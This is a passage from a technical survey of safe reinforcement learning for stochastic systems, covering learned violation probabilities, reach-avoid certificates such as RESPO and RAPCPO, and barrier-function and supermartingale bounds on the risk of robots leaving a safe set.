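The argument for a worst-case value is weaker if the disturbance limit is only a cutoff in the tail of a distribution. Ganai and colleagues warn that planning for the worst case can be excessively conservative, and describe useful guarantees for probabilistic models as an active area of research. Barrier methods that use the noise distribution can account for gusts cancelling each other out, which worst-case analysis does not.

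A designer can also combine the two approaches. For example, a delivery robot might carry any load up to 10 kilograms, while its wheels slip at random. The designer can let an adversary choose the load and use measured probabilities for the slipping. A state is then feasible if some policy keeps the robot safe with at least the required probability for every permitted load.

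## Learning the probability of staying safe

Replacing h with a violation indicator, which is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in a safe one, removes the averaging problem of signed reachability values. The indicator's maximum along a trajectory is 1 if the trajectory contains a violation and 0 otherwise, so the average of this maximum over trajectories is the violation probability. A program can learn this probability from ordinary transition data, but discounting distorts it, and it is hard to estimate when violations are rare.

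### A recursion for the violation probability

Let φ(s) be the probability of at least one violation when a policy starts in state s. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that

φ(s) = max{ 1[s is unsafe], E[φ(s′)] },

where the first term is the violation indicator and the expectation is over the next state s′. The proof takes two lines. If s is unsafe, the run already contains a violation, so both sides equal 1. If s is safe, the run contains a violation exactly when the part after s does, and the probability of that is the average of φ(s′).

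A learner observes only one sampled s′ at a time, so its target is max{1[s is unsafe], φ(s′)}. Whether this target is 1 or φ(s′) depends only on s, so taking the maximum before or after averaging gives the same result. If s is safe and the next state has a violation probability of 0.1 or 0.7 with equal chance, both orders give 0.4. The target is therefore unbiased, or correct on average, if φ(s′) is correct. But the errors of a partly trained network still spread from each state to the states before it.

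Control engineers had already worked out how to compute such probabilities when the dynamics are known. Abate, Prandini and colleagues did so with dynamic programming in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2008). Let φ_k(s) be the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve with k steps left. With no steps left, it is 1 in unsafe states and 0 in safe ones. The program then works backwards, and for every safe state it computes

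φ_k(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) φ_{k−1}(s′).

Suppose a drone is hovering next to a wall, where each step carries a 2% risk of collision. Moving away carries a one-time risk of 5%, after which the drone is safe. With two steps left, staying has a risk of 4.0%, so it is the better choice. With three steps left, the risk of staying is 5.9%, so the drone should move away. The safest action in the same position depends on how much time is left, so a policy that does not observe the time cannot always choose it.

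*Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2024) adds the remaining time to the state. The system receives a reward of 1 if it is still safe when the time runs out and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then the probability of staying safe, and standard reinforcement learning algorithms can maximise it without knowing the transition probabilities.

### Weighting reward by the chance of staying safe

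The 2023 algorithm RESPO, from *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combined a learned violation probability with reward maximisation. Its designers wanted to extend the method of *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* to random dynamics. Let V_r(s) and V_c(s) be the expected discounted reward and cost from state s, and let φ*(s) be the violation probability under the safest policy. RESPO maximises the average over starting states of

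(1 − φ*(s)) V_r(s) − φ*(s) V_c(s),

with the additional requirement that V_c(s) = 0 with probability 1 − φ*(s). If a state can be completely safe, φ* is 0 and the policy maximises reward without causing violations. If a violation is unavoidable, φ* is 1 and the policy only limits the damage. Between these extremes, both aims have some weight.

The older method minimises the worst violation along the trajectory, so returning to safety brings no benefit if the worst has already happened. The paper demonstrates this with a point whose position and speed must both stay between −5 and 5. Every unsafe state has a cost of 1. When the point starts too close to a limit to stop in time, its highest cost is 1 whatever it does next, and the older method's policy never brings it back. RESPO adds up the costs, so each further unsafe step raises the total, and its policy returns to the feasible set.

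The "safest" policy in this definition is the one with the lowest expected cost, which may not have the lowest violation probability. Suppose one policy is unsafe for one step in every run, and another is unsafe for 100 steps in 2% of runs. Ignoring discounting, their expected costs are 1 and 2. Under RESPO's definition the first policy is safest and φ* is 1, even though the second has a violation probability of only 2%.

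RESPO must learn φ* while the policy is still changing, so its convergence proof requires four learning speeds. From fastest to slowest, the program updates:

1. the critics that predict reward and cost;
2. the policy;
3. the estimate of φ*;
4. the Lagrange multiplier on cost.

If the estimate of φ* is updated too fast, it follows the current policy, which may be far from the safest one. The estimate is then near zero for states that a better policy could keep safe. If it is updated too slowly, the multiplier grows very large in the meantime and reward has almost no influence. Changing the update speed by a factor of 10 in either direction roughly halved the reward, and changing it by a factor of 100 reduced the reward to almost nothing.

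The proof applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, and it requires each learning rate to become negligible compared with the next faster one. In the experiments, however, all four learning rates fell linearly to zero in a fixed ratio of 20 : 6 : 2 : 1, so the multiplier was only twice as slow as the estimate of φ*.

The tests covered six simulated tasks, with five training runs per method. In PointButton, a robot must press a series of buttons while avoiding moving obstacles, hazardous areas and wrong buttons. The deterministic reachability method earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. In a task where a running robot must not go too far backwards, RESPO had no violations and earned the highest reward of the safe methods.

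A Lagrangian method with a budget of zero also had few violations but earned almost no reward, for the reason given in the second section. Adding the estimate of φ* to the older method while keeping its constraint on the worst violation led to high costs. RESPO's results therefore depend on both the estimated probability and the summed cost.

These tests provide less evidence about random dynamics than the theory might suggest, because the paper describes adding noise to the transitions in only one of the six tasks. In that task, a drone flies in a circle between two boundaries. RESPO came close to zero violations, while PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward with costs near its budget.

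### A hard constraint that noise makes impossible

RESPO requires that V_c(s) = 0 with probability 1 − φ*(s), which is clear when φ* is 0 or 1. With unbounded noise, however, φ* is often above zero in every state. V_c is an expectation, so it is a single number for a given state and policy, and it equals zero only if a violation never happens. If even the safest policy has some risk, V_c is positive under every policy, and no policy satisfies the constraint as written.

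A more generous reading applies the constraint to the cost of each run, so that a run from s must have zero cost with probability at least 1 − φ*(s). The policy must then be as safe as the safest policy. In the one-dimensional system with noise of standard deviation 0.25 and 1,000 steps, φ* is 6% and only the policy that always takes action 0 qualifies, but it earns no reward. A designer willing to accept a 10% risk could allow an action of 0.06, but the formulation has no parameter for setting that tolerance.

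RESPO's multiplier never falls during training, as with any method that sets the budget to zero. In the experiments, it stops rising because its learning rate shrinks to zero. The multiplier's final value and the balance between reward and safety therefore depend on the learning rate and the length of training.

The designer can fix the constraint by requiring the policy's own probability of a violation to be at most a chosen δ from each starting state. This is the joint chance constraint of the third section, and it still makes sense when every state has some risk.

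### Staying within a tolerated risk during training

Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, had already used a fixed tolerance, α. They try to find every state from which some policy keeps the violation probability at or below α, rather than to maximise reward. They also try to keep the risk within α while collecting the data.

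A Lyapunov function L(s) enforces the tolerance α. L(s) is at most α in every state that the current policy can keep safe enough, at least 1 in every unsafe state, and at least the average of L over the next states in every safe state. Applying this last condition repeatedly along a run shows that the violation probability is at most L(s), and therefore at most α. Any new policy that satisfies the same condition has the same limit.

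To construct L, the program takes the current policy's violation probability and adds a small allowance ε for each expected remaining step. With α = 20%, a state with a risk of 10% and 50 expected steps left could have an allowance of 0.2 percentage points per step. But the same ε applies to every state, so it must be small enough for the state that permits the smallest allowance. If another state has a risk of 19.9% and 50 expected steps left, ε falls to 0.002 points, and the next policy can take hardly any new risks.

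If the probabilities are exact, every policy in the sequence keeps the risk at or below α when it starts from a state already found to be safe, and the set of such states never shrinks. Huh and Yang acknowledge that these guarantees no longer hold when neural networks approximate the probabilities.

Exploration is also difficult because the program initially treats unvisited states as dangerous. A safe policy avoids those states, so it never collects the data that could correct the assumption. Huh and Yang therefore train a second policy to collect data by taking as much risk as the Lyapunov condition allows. This policy reaches the edge of the known safe set and sometimes goes beyond it.

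After 100 million steps of experience in a simple motion task with random disturbances, this exploring version found 44% of the truly safe states, compared with 34% for ordinary Q-learning. On a simulated robot arm, it wrongly classified 4.1% of all states as safe, compared with 7.3% for the baseline. Its results varied widely between training runs, and Huh and Yang suggest training several times and keeping the best result. In their tests, they could compare each result with the true safe set, but on a real machine the designer would need extensive test runs to identify the best one.

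### Reaching a goal with a required probability

The reach-avoid probability is the chance of reaching the goal without first entering an unsafe state. It includes the goal because a machine can often avoid violations by doing nothing. A warehouse vehicle that never leaves its charger will not hit anyone, so the designer also has to require that it reaches the loading dock.

In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) minimise an operating cost, such as battery use, while requiring the probability of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state to be at least p. They define a reach-avoid probability certificate as any function that never exceeds the true probability. The simplest example equals 1 in the goal, 0 in unsafe states, and the discount factor γ times its average value over next states everywhere else. A run that succeeds after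 T steps contributes γ^T, which is at most 1, so the function cannot exceed the true probability. However, it gives a learner no useful signal until some run reaches the goal.

To provide a denser signal, Pan and colleagues use a clamped Bellman operator,

V(s) = max{ h(s), min{ g(s), γ E[V(s′)] } }.

Here h is M in unsafe states and −M elsewhere, where M is a positive constant. The function g is −M in the goal and positive elsewhere. The formula therefore sets V to −M in the goal and M in unsafe states. In all other states, V is the smaller of g(s) and the discounted average of V over next states. The designer can vary g outside the goal, for example with distance from the goal, to give the learner information before its first success.

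If V(s) is negative, the reach-avoid probability is at least −V(s)/M. A success after T steps adds at most γ^T to this bound, while a failure adds nothing or lowers it, which can make the bound looser than the simple certificate. For example, suppose the next step leads to the goal with probability 80% and to an unsafe state with probability 20%. With γ = 0.99, the simple certificate gives a lower bound of 79%, and the clamped certificate gives 59%.

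Unlike the theorem, the training target clamps each sampled next value instead of their average. The order of clamping and averaging matters, as it did for signed reachability values, but the difference is harmless here because g is positive outside the goal, so a clamped failure can never count as a partial success. Suppose g is 0.1M, and success and failure are equally likely at the next step. Clamping the average gives 0, which is no guarantee of success. Clamping each sample gives 0.495 − 0.05, or 44.5%, which is closer to the true 50% and still below it.

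### What discounting does to a probability

The factor γ^T makes the certificate very conservative when the goal is far away. With γ = 0.99 and 200 steps to the goal, γ^T is 0.134, so a true probability of 95% appears as about 13%. The table gives the corresponding numbers for other discount factors and distances, based on discounting alone. The clamped version can be even lower because it also subtracts something for failures.

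| Discount factor | 50 steps to the goal | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 57% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 78% | 35% |
| 0.9999 | 95% | 93% | 86% |

At γ = 0.99, no policy that needs 200 steps can have a certificate above 13.4%, even if it always succeeds. A requirement of 50% would therefore reject every such policy. Raising γ raises this limit but slows learning, as with the discounted reachability value.

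Discounting lowers the estimated probability, which is cautious when the program estimates success, as the discounted certificate does. It is more dangerous when the program estimates violations, because it then understates the risk. RESPO multiplies the next state's estimated violation probability by γ, so a violation T steps away counts as γ^T. If each step has a 1% risk of violation and the run never ends, a violation is certain, yet with γ = 0.99 RESPO's estimate is only about 50%.

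The discounted number is still the probability that the event occurs, but in a run that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. With γ = 0.99, such a run lasts about 100 steps on average. If the designer knows the real horizon, it is better to add the remaining time to the state and drop the discount, as Hoshino and Nakahira do.

Pan and colleagues instead divide the certificate by a compensation factor, the average of γ^T over runs that reach the goal. A neural network learns this factor from those runs. In the 200-step example, dividing 0.127 by 0.134 recovers the original 95%.

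They state that the corrected number is not a certified bound. If the factor were exact, the corrected number would not exceed the true probability. But if the network estimates the factor as 0.12 instead of 0.134, a true probability of 95% is reported as 106%. Such errors are most likely in states from which few runs succeed, because those states provide little data for the factor. A designer who needs a guarantee has to use the uncorrected certificate, which is itself valid only if the network has learned V accurately.

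### RAPCPO under action noise

Pan and colleagues build these estimates into an algorithm called RAPCPO. In states where the corrected probability is below p, the algorithm updates the policy only to make success more likely. In other states, it also updates the policy to lower the cost. If the two updates conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other. The algorithm provably converges to a local optimum of this modified problem, but that optimum may not satisfy the original probability requirement.

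Two of the test tasks, a hopping robot and a running robot, had 10% Gaussian noise on the actions. RAPCPO used p = 0.5. The table gives the average cost over all runs and an approximate success rate derived from the paper's separate averages for successful and failed runs.

| Method | Hopper: cost | Hopper: success | HalfCheetah: cost | HalfCheetah: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPCPO | 43 | 91% | 43 | 78% |
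| RESPO | 73 | 95% | 82 | 84% |
| RC-PPO, designed for deterministic dynamics | 65 | 92% | 71 | 77% |
| PPO with fixed penalties | 107 | 85% | 122 | 75% |
| PPO with a CVaR limit | 69 | 52% | 57 | 37% |
| Sauté RL | 57 | 43% | 51 | 35% |

RAPCPO had the lowest cost on both tasks, about 40% below RESPO's on Hopper and almost 50% below it on HalfCheetah. Pan and colleagues also report that RAPCPO reached the goal more often than the other methods, but their cost averages suggest that RESPO succeeded slightly more often. The success rates derived from those averages may be off by a few points, since RAPCPO's rates in another table in the paper are 94% on Hopper and 80% on HalfCheetah. Sauté RL and the CVaR method kept costs down partly by staying in safe places without completing the task.

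The design of the comparison also favours RAPCPO. The constrained methods cannot express a required success probability, so Pan and colleagues gave them a reward for reaching the goal and a cost budget equal to RAPCPO's average cost. RAPCPO used a discount factor of 0.999 and the others used 0.99, although the paper reports that the others did much worse with 0.999.

The ablations each change one part of RAPCPO. Replacing the clamped certificate with the simple one cut the success rate from 94% to 32% on Hopper and from 80% to 44% on HalfCheetah, with the same amount of training. Because the simple certificate gives the tighter bound in theory, its worse results support the argument about sparse signals. Removing the compensation factor led to policies with higher costs, because the uncorrected estimate kept the safety constraint stricter than p required.

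The required probability p did not predict the actual success rate well. On Hopper, the robot hardly moved with p = 0, since standing still has the lowest cost. Any value from 0.1 to 0.7 gave a high success rate at moderate extra cost. Values from 0.8 to 1.0 raised the cost sharply but barely improved the success rate, probably because, with this much noise, few states can reach an estimated probability that high, so the program can rarely reduce the cost.

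A designer who sets p to 0.1 therefore gets a much more reliable robot than requested, and the robot probably uses more energy as a result. Pan and colleagues attribute the extra reliability to the updates, which improve the success probability even in states that already meet the requirement. In practice, p is a tuning setting, and the designer has to measure the success rate after training.

### Learning from rare violations

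An unbiased target is of little use if the data contain almost no violations. Estimating a violation probability of 0.1% with a standard error of a tenth of its value requires about 100,000 independent runs. RESPO's training used 9 million steps per task, or 9,000 runs if each lasts 1,000 steps. A policy with a 0.1% risk of violation per run would fail in about nine of them.

The recursion can reduce this number if the program can choose where runs start. Suppose a violation requires three slips in a row, each with a probability of 10%. If every run starts before the first slip, all three occur in only one run in a thousand, so the program needs about 100,000 runs. If runs can also start after the first and second slips, 2,700 short trials of each slip, 8,100 in total, give the same accuracy. Choosing where runs start is easy in many simulators but may be dangerous or impossible on a physical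 machine.

Another option is to train the network more often on violations already recorded. Huh and Yang fill 20% of each training batch with unsafe states so that the network does not forget where they are. This does not bias the estimate elsewhere, because it changes only how often the network trains on each state, not what follows from that state. Oversampling the transitions that lead into a violation would bias the estimate. If 1% of transitions from a state end in a violation but they make up 20% of the training samples from that state, the network will learn a risk of 20%.

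Hoshino and Nakahira use knowledge of the dynamics to fill the gaps in the data. They describe motion in continuous time, with a drift f that depends on state and action and continuous random disturbances of strength σ. Let Ψ(τ, x) be the highest achievable probability of staying safe for a further time τ from state x. In one dimension, under the best action, it satisfies

∂Ψ/∂τ = f ∂Ψ/∂x + ½ σ² ∂²Ψ/∂x².

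Ψ is 0 at the boundary of the safe set, and inside the set it is 1 when no time remains. The first term on the right describes how the drift carries the system towards safer or riskier states, and the second describes how noise spreads the risk inwards from the boundary. Physics-informed learning trains a neural network to fit the data and satisfy this equation, so the network can estimate the risk in states that no run has visited.

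The equation also connects short and long horizons. Suppose a boat drifts without power in the middle of a channel, one metre from each bank. Consider the period over which random gusts would spread its position by a standard deviation of one metre in open water. The boat has a 37% chance of not touching a bank during that period. The equation gives 11% for a period twice as long, without requiring observations of runs that long.

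Based on simulations, Hoshino and Nakahira claim that their method can estimate long-term risk from short samples and learn roughly as well from fewer unsafe events. To use the equation, the designer must know f and σ at least approximately, which many reinforcement learning methods do not require. The theory assumes that noise acts directly on every state variable. A car with random acceleration does not meet this condition, because the noise affects its position only through its speed. The model also excludes sudden shocks, because it assumes that disturbances move the system continuously.

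### Signs of a miscalibrated critic

A probability critic is calibrated if its predictions match how often violations occur. For example, about 5% of runs from states where it predicts a 5% risk should contain a violation. The most direct check is to collect states with similar predictions and run the policy from them. If the critic is calibrated, 400 runs at a predicted risk of 5% should produce about 20 violations, give or take 9. Forty violations would show that the critic is too optimistic. For a predicted risk of 0.1%, 400 runs are too few to check the critic reliably, because the expected number of violations is less than one.

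A designer can also use the critic's predictions to detect an error before many runs fail. With a fixed policy and no discount, the average prediction across runs should stay the same as they proceed, if failed runs count as 100% and runs that finished safely count as 0%. Suppose the average predicted risk is 2% at the start and 6% after 100 steps. At least one of these averages must be wrong. If the later predictions agree with the observed failures, the error is in the early ones. With a discounted critic, the average prediction rises even when the critic has learned perfectly. For γ = 0.99, it rises by about 1% of its value per step until the first violation.

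Some training techniques bias estimates in a known direction. Huh and Yang train two critics and use the lower predicted risk to avoid overestimation. If both critics are noisy, the lower prediction tends to be too low, which can make dangerous states look safe. In RAPCPO, a corrected probability above 100% is a clear sign that V or the compensation factor is wrong.

RESPO's estimate is meant to predict the risk under the safest policy, so a higher failure rate under the current policy does not prove it wrong. To check the estimate, the designer can train a separate policy on cost alone and measure how often it fails. If the estimate is close to 1 in states where this policy rarely fails, RESPO is giving up reward to limit damage that the robot could have avoided altogether.

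## Proving a safety bound with barrier functions and supermartingales

Test runs can check a learned safety critic only in the states they visit. A barrier function instead allows a proof about the whole run from a condition on single steps. If the condition holds, a system without noise stays safe forever. When there is noise, the condition gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation over a stated number of steps. That limit may be close to the true risk or close to 100%, depending on the barrier function.

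### A condition on one step

A barrier function b(s) is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, so its sign is the opposite of the constraint function h. In the discrete-time version that Cosner and colleagues use, the controller must choose an action at every step such that

b(s′) ≥ α b(s),

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. With α = 0.9, the barrier value can fall by at most 10% per step. After k steps it is at least α^k b(s₀), which cannot be negative if b(s₀) was not, so a noise-free system never leaves the safe set. A small α lets the system approach the boundary quickly, and α = 1 forbids any loss of margin.

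Every safe state must have at least one action that satisfies the condition, which rules out many obvious choices of b. For the braking car, b cannot be the distance d to the obstacle, because d can still be positive when the car is too close to stop. The choice b = d − v²/20, which is the negative of the first section's certificate F, works because full braking keeps b constant.

### What remains when the next value is random

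If the noise is unbounded, there may be no action that guarantees the condition. The usual change is to require it on average, either as E[b(s′)] ≥ α b(s) or as

E[b(s′)] ≥ b(s) − c,

where c is the largest expected loss per step.

A requirement on the average limits how many runs can leave the safe set, though some still can. The argument uses supermartingales, which are random processes whose expected next value is never above their present value. By Ville's inequality, if a supermartingale is never negative and starts at W₀, the probability that it ever exceeds a level λ is at most W₀/λ. For example, a gambler who starts with £1, plays fair games and cannot borrow has at most a 10% chance of ever holding more than £10. If the chance were 20%, the gambler could stop on passing £10 and hold more than £2 on average, but fair games cannot raise the average above the initial £1.

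To apply this to safety, suppose b never exceeds M, and let

W_k = M − b(s_k) + (K − k)c.

W is never negative during the K steps, because b is at most M. It is a supermartingale, because M − b rises by at most c per step on average while the last term falls by exactly c. If the system leaves the safe set, b is negative and W exceeds M. Ville's inequality then gives

P(violation within K steps) ≤ (M − b(s₀) + Kc) / M.

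The version with α gives 1 − α^K b(s₀)/M by a similar argument.

The choice of b has a large effect on this bound. Take the one-dimensional system with noise of standard deviation 0.25 and action 0, and let b = 1 − s². The average of s² after one step is 0.0625, so the condition holds with α = 0.9375. Over 100 steps from the centre, the bound on the violation probability is 99.8%, but the true probability is 0.6%.

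*Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* obtains tighter bounds by applying Ville's inequality to a nonlinear function of the barrier value. In this example, replacing s² with its eighth power, s¹⁶, leaves the safe set unchanged. The average of s¹⁶ after one step is only 0.00047, so the bound over 100 steps falls to 4.7%.

The ideal barrier function is the probability of staying safe, where the state includes the remaining time. It never exceeds 1, and under a fixed policy its expected value stays constant from step to step while the system is safe. With M = 1 and c = 0, Ville's bound equals the violation probability. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) examines this connection between value functions and certificates.

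Wang and colleagues impose a barrier-type condition on the long-term probability of safety instead of on the state. A controller that looks only a moment ahead can then limit the risk over a long period. But the controller needs accurate probabilities, and a critic like those in the previous section only approximates them. Its errors can make the supermartingale condition fail in states that nobody has checked.

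### Three bounds from the same numbers

Cosner and colleagues use Freedman's inequality, which, unlike Ville's, accounts for how much the barrier value varies from step to step. To compare the two inequalities with worst-case reasoning, suppose that over a run of 100 steps, the barrier value b starts at 0.8, never exceeds 1, and is expected to fall by at most 0.001 per step. Suppose also that in any step, b can end up at most 0.1 below its expected value, and its standard deviation around that value is at most 0.02.

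In the worst case, b loses 0.101 at every step, which leaves it at 0.093 after seven steps and −0.008 after eight. Worst-case reasoning therefore cannot rule out a violation at step 8. Ville's inequality limits the probability of a violation over all 100 steps to 1 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 30%.

For Freedman's inequality, subtract the total expected loss from the starting value, which leaves 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A violation requires unexpected losses of at least this size. Let x be this margin divided by the largest unexpected drop, so x = 0.7/0.1 = 7. Let v be the total variance divided by the square of that drop, so v = 100 × 0.02²/0.1² = 4. The bound is

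(v / (x + v))^(x + v) · e^x = (4/11)¹¹ · e⁷ ≈ 1.6%.

It is much lower than 30% because unexpected gains and losses partly cancel. Over 100 steps, their sum has a standard deviation of at most 0.2, so a violation requires a deviation 3.5 times that size. If the changes were Gaussian, the probability of a violation would be at most about 0.05%. Freedman's bound is higher because it holds for every distribution within the stated limits, including ones with occasional drops of 0.1.

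The table shows how the bounds change with the length of the run.

| Steps | Worst case | Ville | Freedman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | no violation possible | 20.7% | practically 0 |
| 100 | violation possible | 30% | 1.6% |
| 200 | violation possible | 40% | 16% |
| 300 | violation possible | 50% | 40% |
| 400 | violation possible | 60% | 63% |

Freedman's bound is lower at first but passes Ville's at about 375 steps. Increasing the standard deviation from 0.02 to 0.05 raises Freedman's 100-step bound from 1.6% to 41%, while Ville's stays at 30%. Cosner and colleagues prove that their bound is at least as tight as Ville's if the total variance is no more than the remaining margin times the largest unexpected drop, and the remaining margin is sufficiently far below the maximum of b. The 100-step example with a standard deviation of 0.02 meets both conditions.

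The worst-case method needs only the expected loss and a hard limit on the unexpected drop. Ville's inequality needs neither this limit nor the variance, but b must have a maximum. Without one, b could jump from 0.8 to 1,000 in one run out of a thousand and fall just below zero in all the others. Its average would not fall, yet 99.9% of runs would end in a violation.

Freedman's inequality rules out this case because it assumes a limit on unexpected drops. This means b needs no maximum, but the designer must know that limit and a limit on the variance. The noise can depend on earlier steps and its distribution can change, as long as both limits hold at every step given everything that has happened so far.

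### A simulated walking robot

A robot's distance from an obstacle has no natural maximum, so Ville's bound does not apply to it directly. Cosner and colleagues therefore tested Freedman's bound on a simplified model of a two-legged robot walking past a round obstacle. The model treats the robot as an inverted pendulum, and random disturbances of limited size shift its position and speed. The controller places each foot as close as possible to where a walking controller proposes, while keeping the expected distance from the obstacle at least α times the present distance.

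Cosner and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated trials at three steps per second and compared the failure rates with the bound for several disturbance sizes and values of α. The theoretical risk changed gradually with the size of the disturbance, whereas worst-case reasoning gives only the earliest step at which a violation could happen. They acknowledge that the bound may not be tight, and they leave tests on a physical robot to future work.

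They also simulated a simpler system, in which the state shrinks by 1% per step and noise shifts it by up to 1 in either direction. The worst-case guarantee is only that a state starting at zero or above never falls below −100. With uniform noise, the state's long-run standard deviation is about 4, so almost every run stays far above this limit.

The bound for the walking robot depends heavily on α. Suppose the robot starts 1 metre from the obstacle, each disturbance is at most 5 centimetres and the run lasts 30 steps, or ten seconds. With α = 1, the robot may not move closer to the obstacle on average, and the bound is 0.02%. With α = 0.9, the bound is 98%, or 89% with a tighter calculation of the variance. It is this high because the condition allows the robot to lose 10% of its distance at every step, which would leave only 4% of the original metre after 30 steps. The actual risk may be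 much lower. A designer who wants a useful bound over a long run needs α close to 1, which gives the robot less freedom to take a short route past the obstacle.

### A mistaken proof of certain safety

A guarantee of safety forever is more attractive than a limit on risk over K steps, and for a time researchers believed they had one. In *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, Clark (2020) proposed two barrier conditions for systems that move continuously under Gaussian noise, and claimed that each keeps the system safe at all times with probability one. The condition for a zero barrier function b, which falls to zero at the boundary of the safe set, requires the expected rate of change of b to be at least −b. Without noise, this condition does keep the system safe, because b can decay towards zero but never cross it.

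*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted the claim with a simple system, a point that moves purely at random along a line (Brownian motion). All non-negative positions are safe, and b equals the position. The expected rate of change of b is zero, which is at least −b for every positive b, so the condition always holds. Yet the point can still move below zero. If it starts at 1 and its position has a standard deviation of 1 after one second, it has a 32% chance of crossing zero in the first second and a 92% chance within 100 seconds.

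The error lies in an induction over time. The proof fixes a level of b and divides time into alternating intervals in which b is above or below that level. It shows that the safety property carries over from each interval to the next and concludes that the property always holds, which requires the intervals to cover all of time. But when Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often within any time interval that follows, however short. All the crossing times in the proof then coincide, so the intervals have zero length and the induction does not get past the first crossing.

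Clark's other condition uses a reciprocal barrier function such as 1/b, which grows to infinity at the boundary, and limits how fast that function can grow on average. Because So and colleagues could neither repair the original proof for this case nor find a counterexample, they proved the result in a different way. They also translated the reciprocal condition into a corrected condition on b, which requires the expected rate of change of b to be at least σ²/b minus a term that vanishes at the boundary, where σ is the strength of the noise in b.

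This correction makes the condition very hard to satisfy. With σ = 1, the controller must push the system away from the boundary at a speed of about 10 when b is 0.1, and about 1,000 when b is 0.001. No real motor can supply a push that grows without limit. The push must also grow fast enough near the boundary. So and colleagues prove that, with noise of constant strength, the system can still reach the boundary under a push proportional to 1/√b, even though that push becomes infinite there. A push of at least σ²/(2b) keeps the system from reaching the boundary.

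A computer also acts only at intervals, so the system can cross the safety boundary before the next decision. Cosner and colleagues raise this objection to continuous-time guarantees in general, because such guarantees usually assume a controller that reacts infinitely fast. Five later works listed by So and colleagues relied on the zero-barrier claim. A designer who uses one of them should replace the promise of certain safety with a probability of staying safe over a finite time, which researchers had already derived from the same condition.

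### Training a neural network as a certificate

Finding a barrier function by hand is difficult for a complicated robot, but a neural network can learn one. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021) trained networks to prove that a policy brings a stochastic system to a stable region, and tested them on two reinforcement learning tasks. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to reach-avoid tasks.

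A reach-avoid supermartingale V is a function of the system's state that is never negative, is at most 1 in every starting state, and is at least β in every unsafe state. Its expected value must fall by at least a fixed amount ε per step until V reaches β or the system reaches the goal. By Ville's inequality, V reaches β with probability at most 1/β. In the other runs, the system must reach the goal, because V cannot fall by ε on average forever without becoming negative. The system therefore reaches the goal without entering an unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/β, which is 95% for β = 20.

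The guarantee has no time limit, even if the noise is unbounded. This is consistent with the first section's result that such noise eventually drives many systems out of the safe set, because here the system only has to stay safe until it reaches the goal.

Training alone does not prove these inequalities, because it uses a finite sample of states. The program therefore alternates between training and checking:

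1. Train V with a penalty for every sampled state that breaks one of the conditions.
2. Divide the state space into small cells and check a stricter version of the conditions at the centre of each cell.
3. Add the centres that fail to the training data and return to the first step.
4. Stop when every centre passes.

The stricter check lets us draw conclusions about the states between the centres. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast a function can change. If two states differ by at most r in every variable, the function values differ by at most L × r. Suppose the expected fall in V exceeds the required ε by 0.1 at a centre, and L is 20 for the quantity being checked. The condition then holds for every state within 0.005 of the centre in every variable.

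The program also has to average V over the noise at each centre, and a random sample would give only an estimate. The 2021 stability paper introduced an efficient way to compute a guaranteed upper limit on this average. One way to get such a limit is to divide the possible noise values into small regions, multiply the highest value of V in each region by the region's probability, and add the results.

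The number of cells limits how large a system can be. With cells 0.01 wide, a variable that ranges from −1 to 1 needs 200 cells. Two such variables need 40,000 cells, and four need 1.6 billion. Halving L doubles the permitted width and reduces the count for four variables to 100 million. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) therefore penalizes large Lipschitz constants during training. The product of each layer's largest sum of absolute weights is an upper bound on the network's constant, and the penalty applies when this product exceeds a chosen threshold.

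The problem is harder when the required probability is high. For a success probability of 99.9999%, V must rise from 1 in the starting states to 1,000,000 in the unsafe ones, so it has to be very steep somewhere. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train the network to represent the logarithm of V instead, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. They also found a fast way to compute tighter limits on L. With both changes, they consistently verified success probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

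That number depends on the noise model. If the model leaves out a sensor fault that occurs in one run out of 10,000, the real failure rate could be a hundred times the certified one. Such a low failure rate is also hard to confirm by testing. The certificate is still useful because it excludes failures from the modelled noise, so the designer can concentrate on what the model leaves out.

A certificate may fail because the policy is unsafe or because the network has not found a suitable V. Training the policy and certificate together can help when the policy is unsafe. The method of Žikelić and colleagues can check a fixed policy, adjust one that fails or learn a new one from scratch, and they tested it on three reinforcement learning tasks. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a controller and a certificate jointly for continuous-time systems, so that the certificate's conditions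 directly influence how the controller changes. It also certifies a success probability of at least 1 − 1/β.

### Barrier constraints inside a learning planner

These certificates require a known model of the dynamics and the noise. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* removes this requirement with PECTS, a method that learns the dynamics, the reward and the barrier function while controlling the robot. A sensor labels nearby states as safe or unsafe, and the barrier network learns to separate them. Several other networks predict the next state and its spread, as in the method of Thomas and colleagues.

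At every step, PECTS samples many sequences of 25 or 40 actions and simulates each one with the learned models. It replaces the start of any sequence that breaks the barrier condition with the start of one that satisfies it, and then executes the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward. If it fails five times to find an acceptable sequence, it ignores the reward and tries to restore the safety margin.

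Averaging the barrier network over all possible next states would take too long, so PECTS uses a simpler and stricter test. It requires

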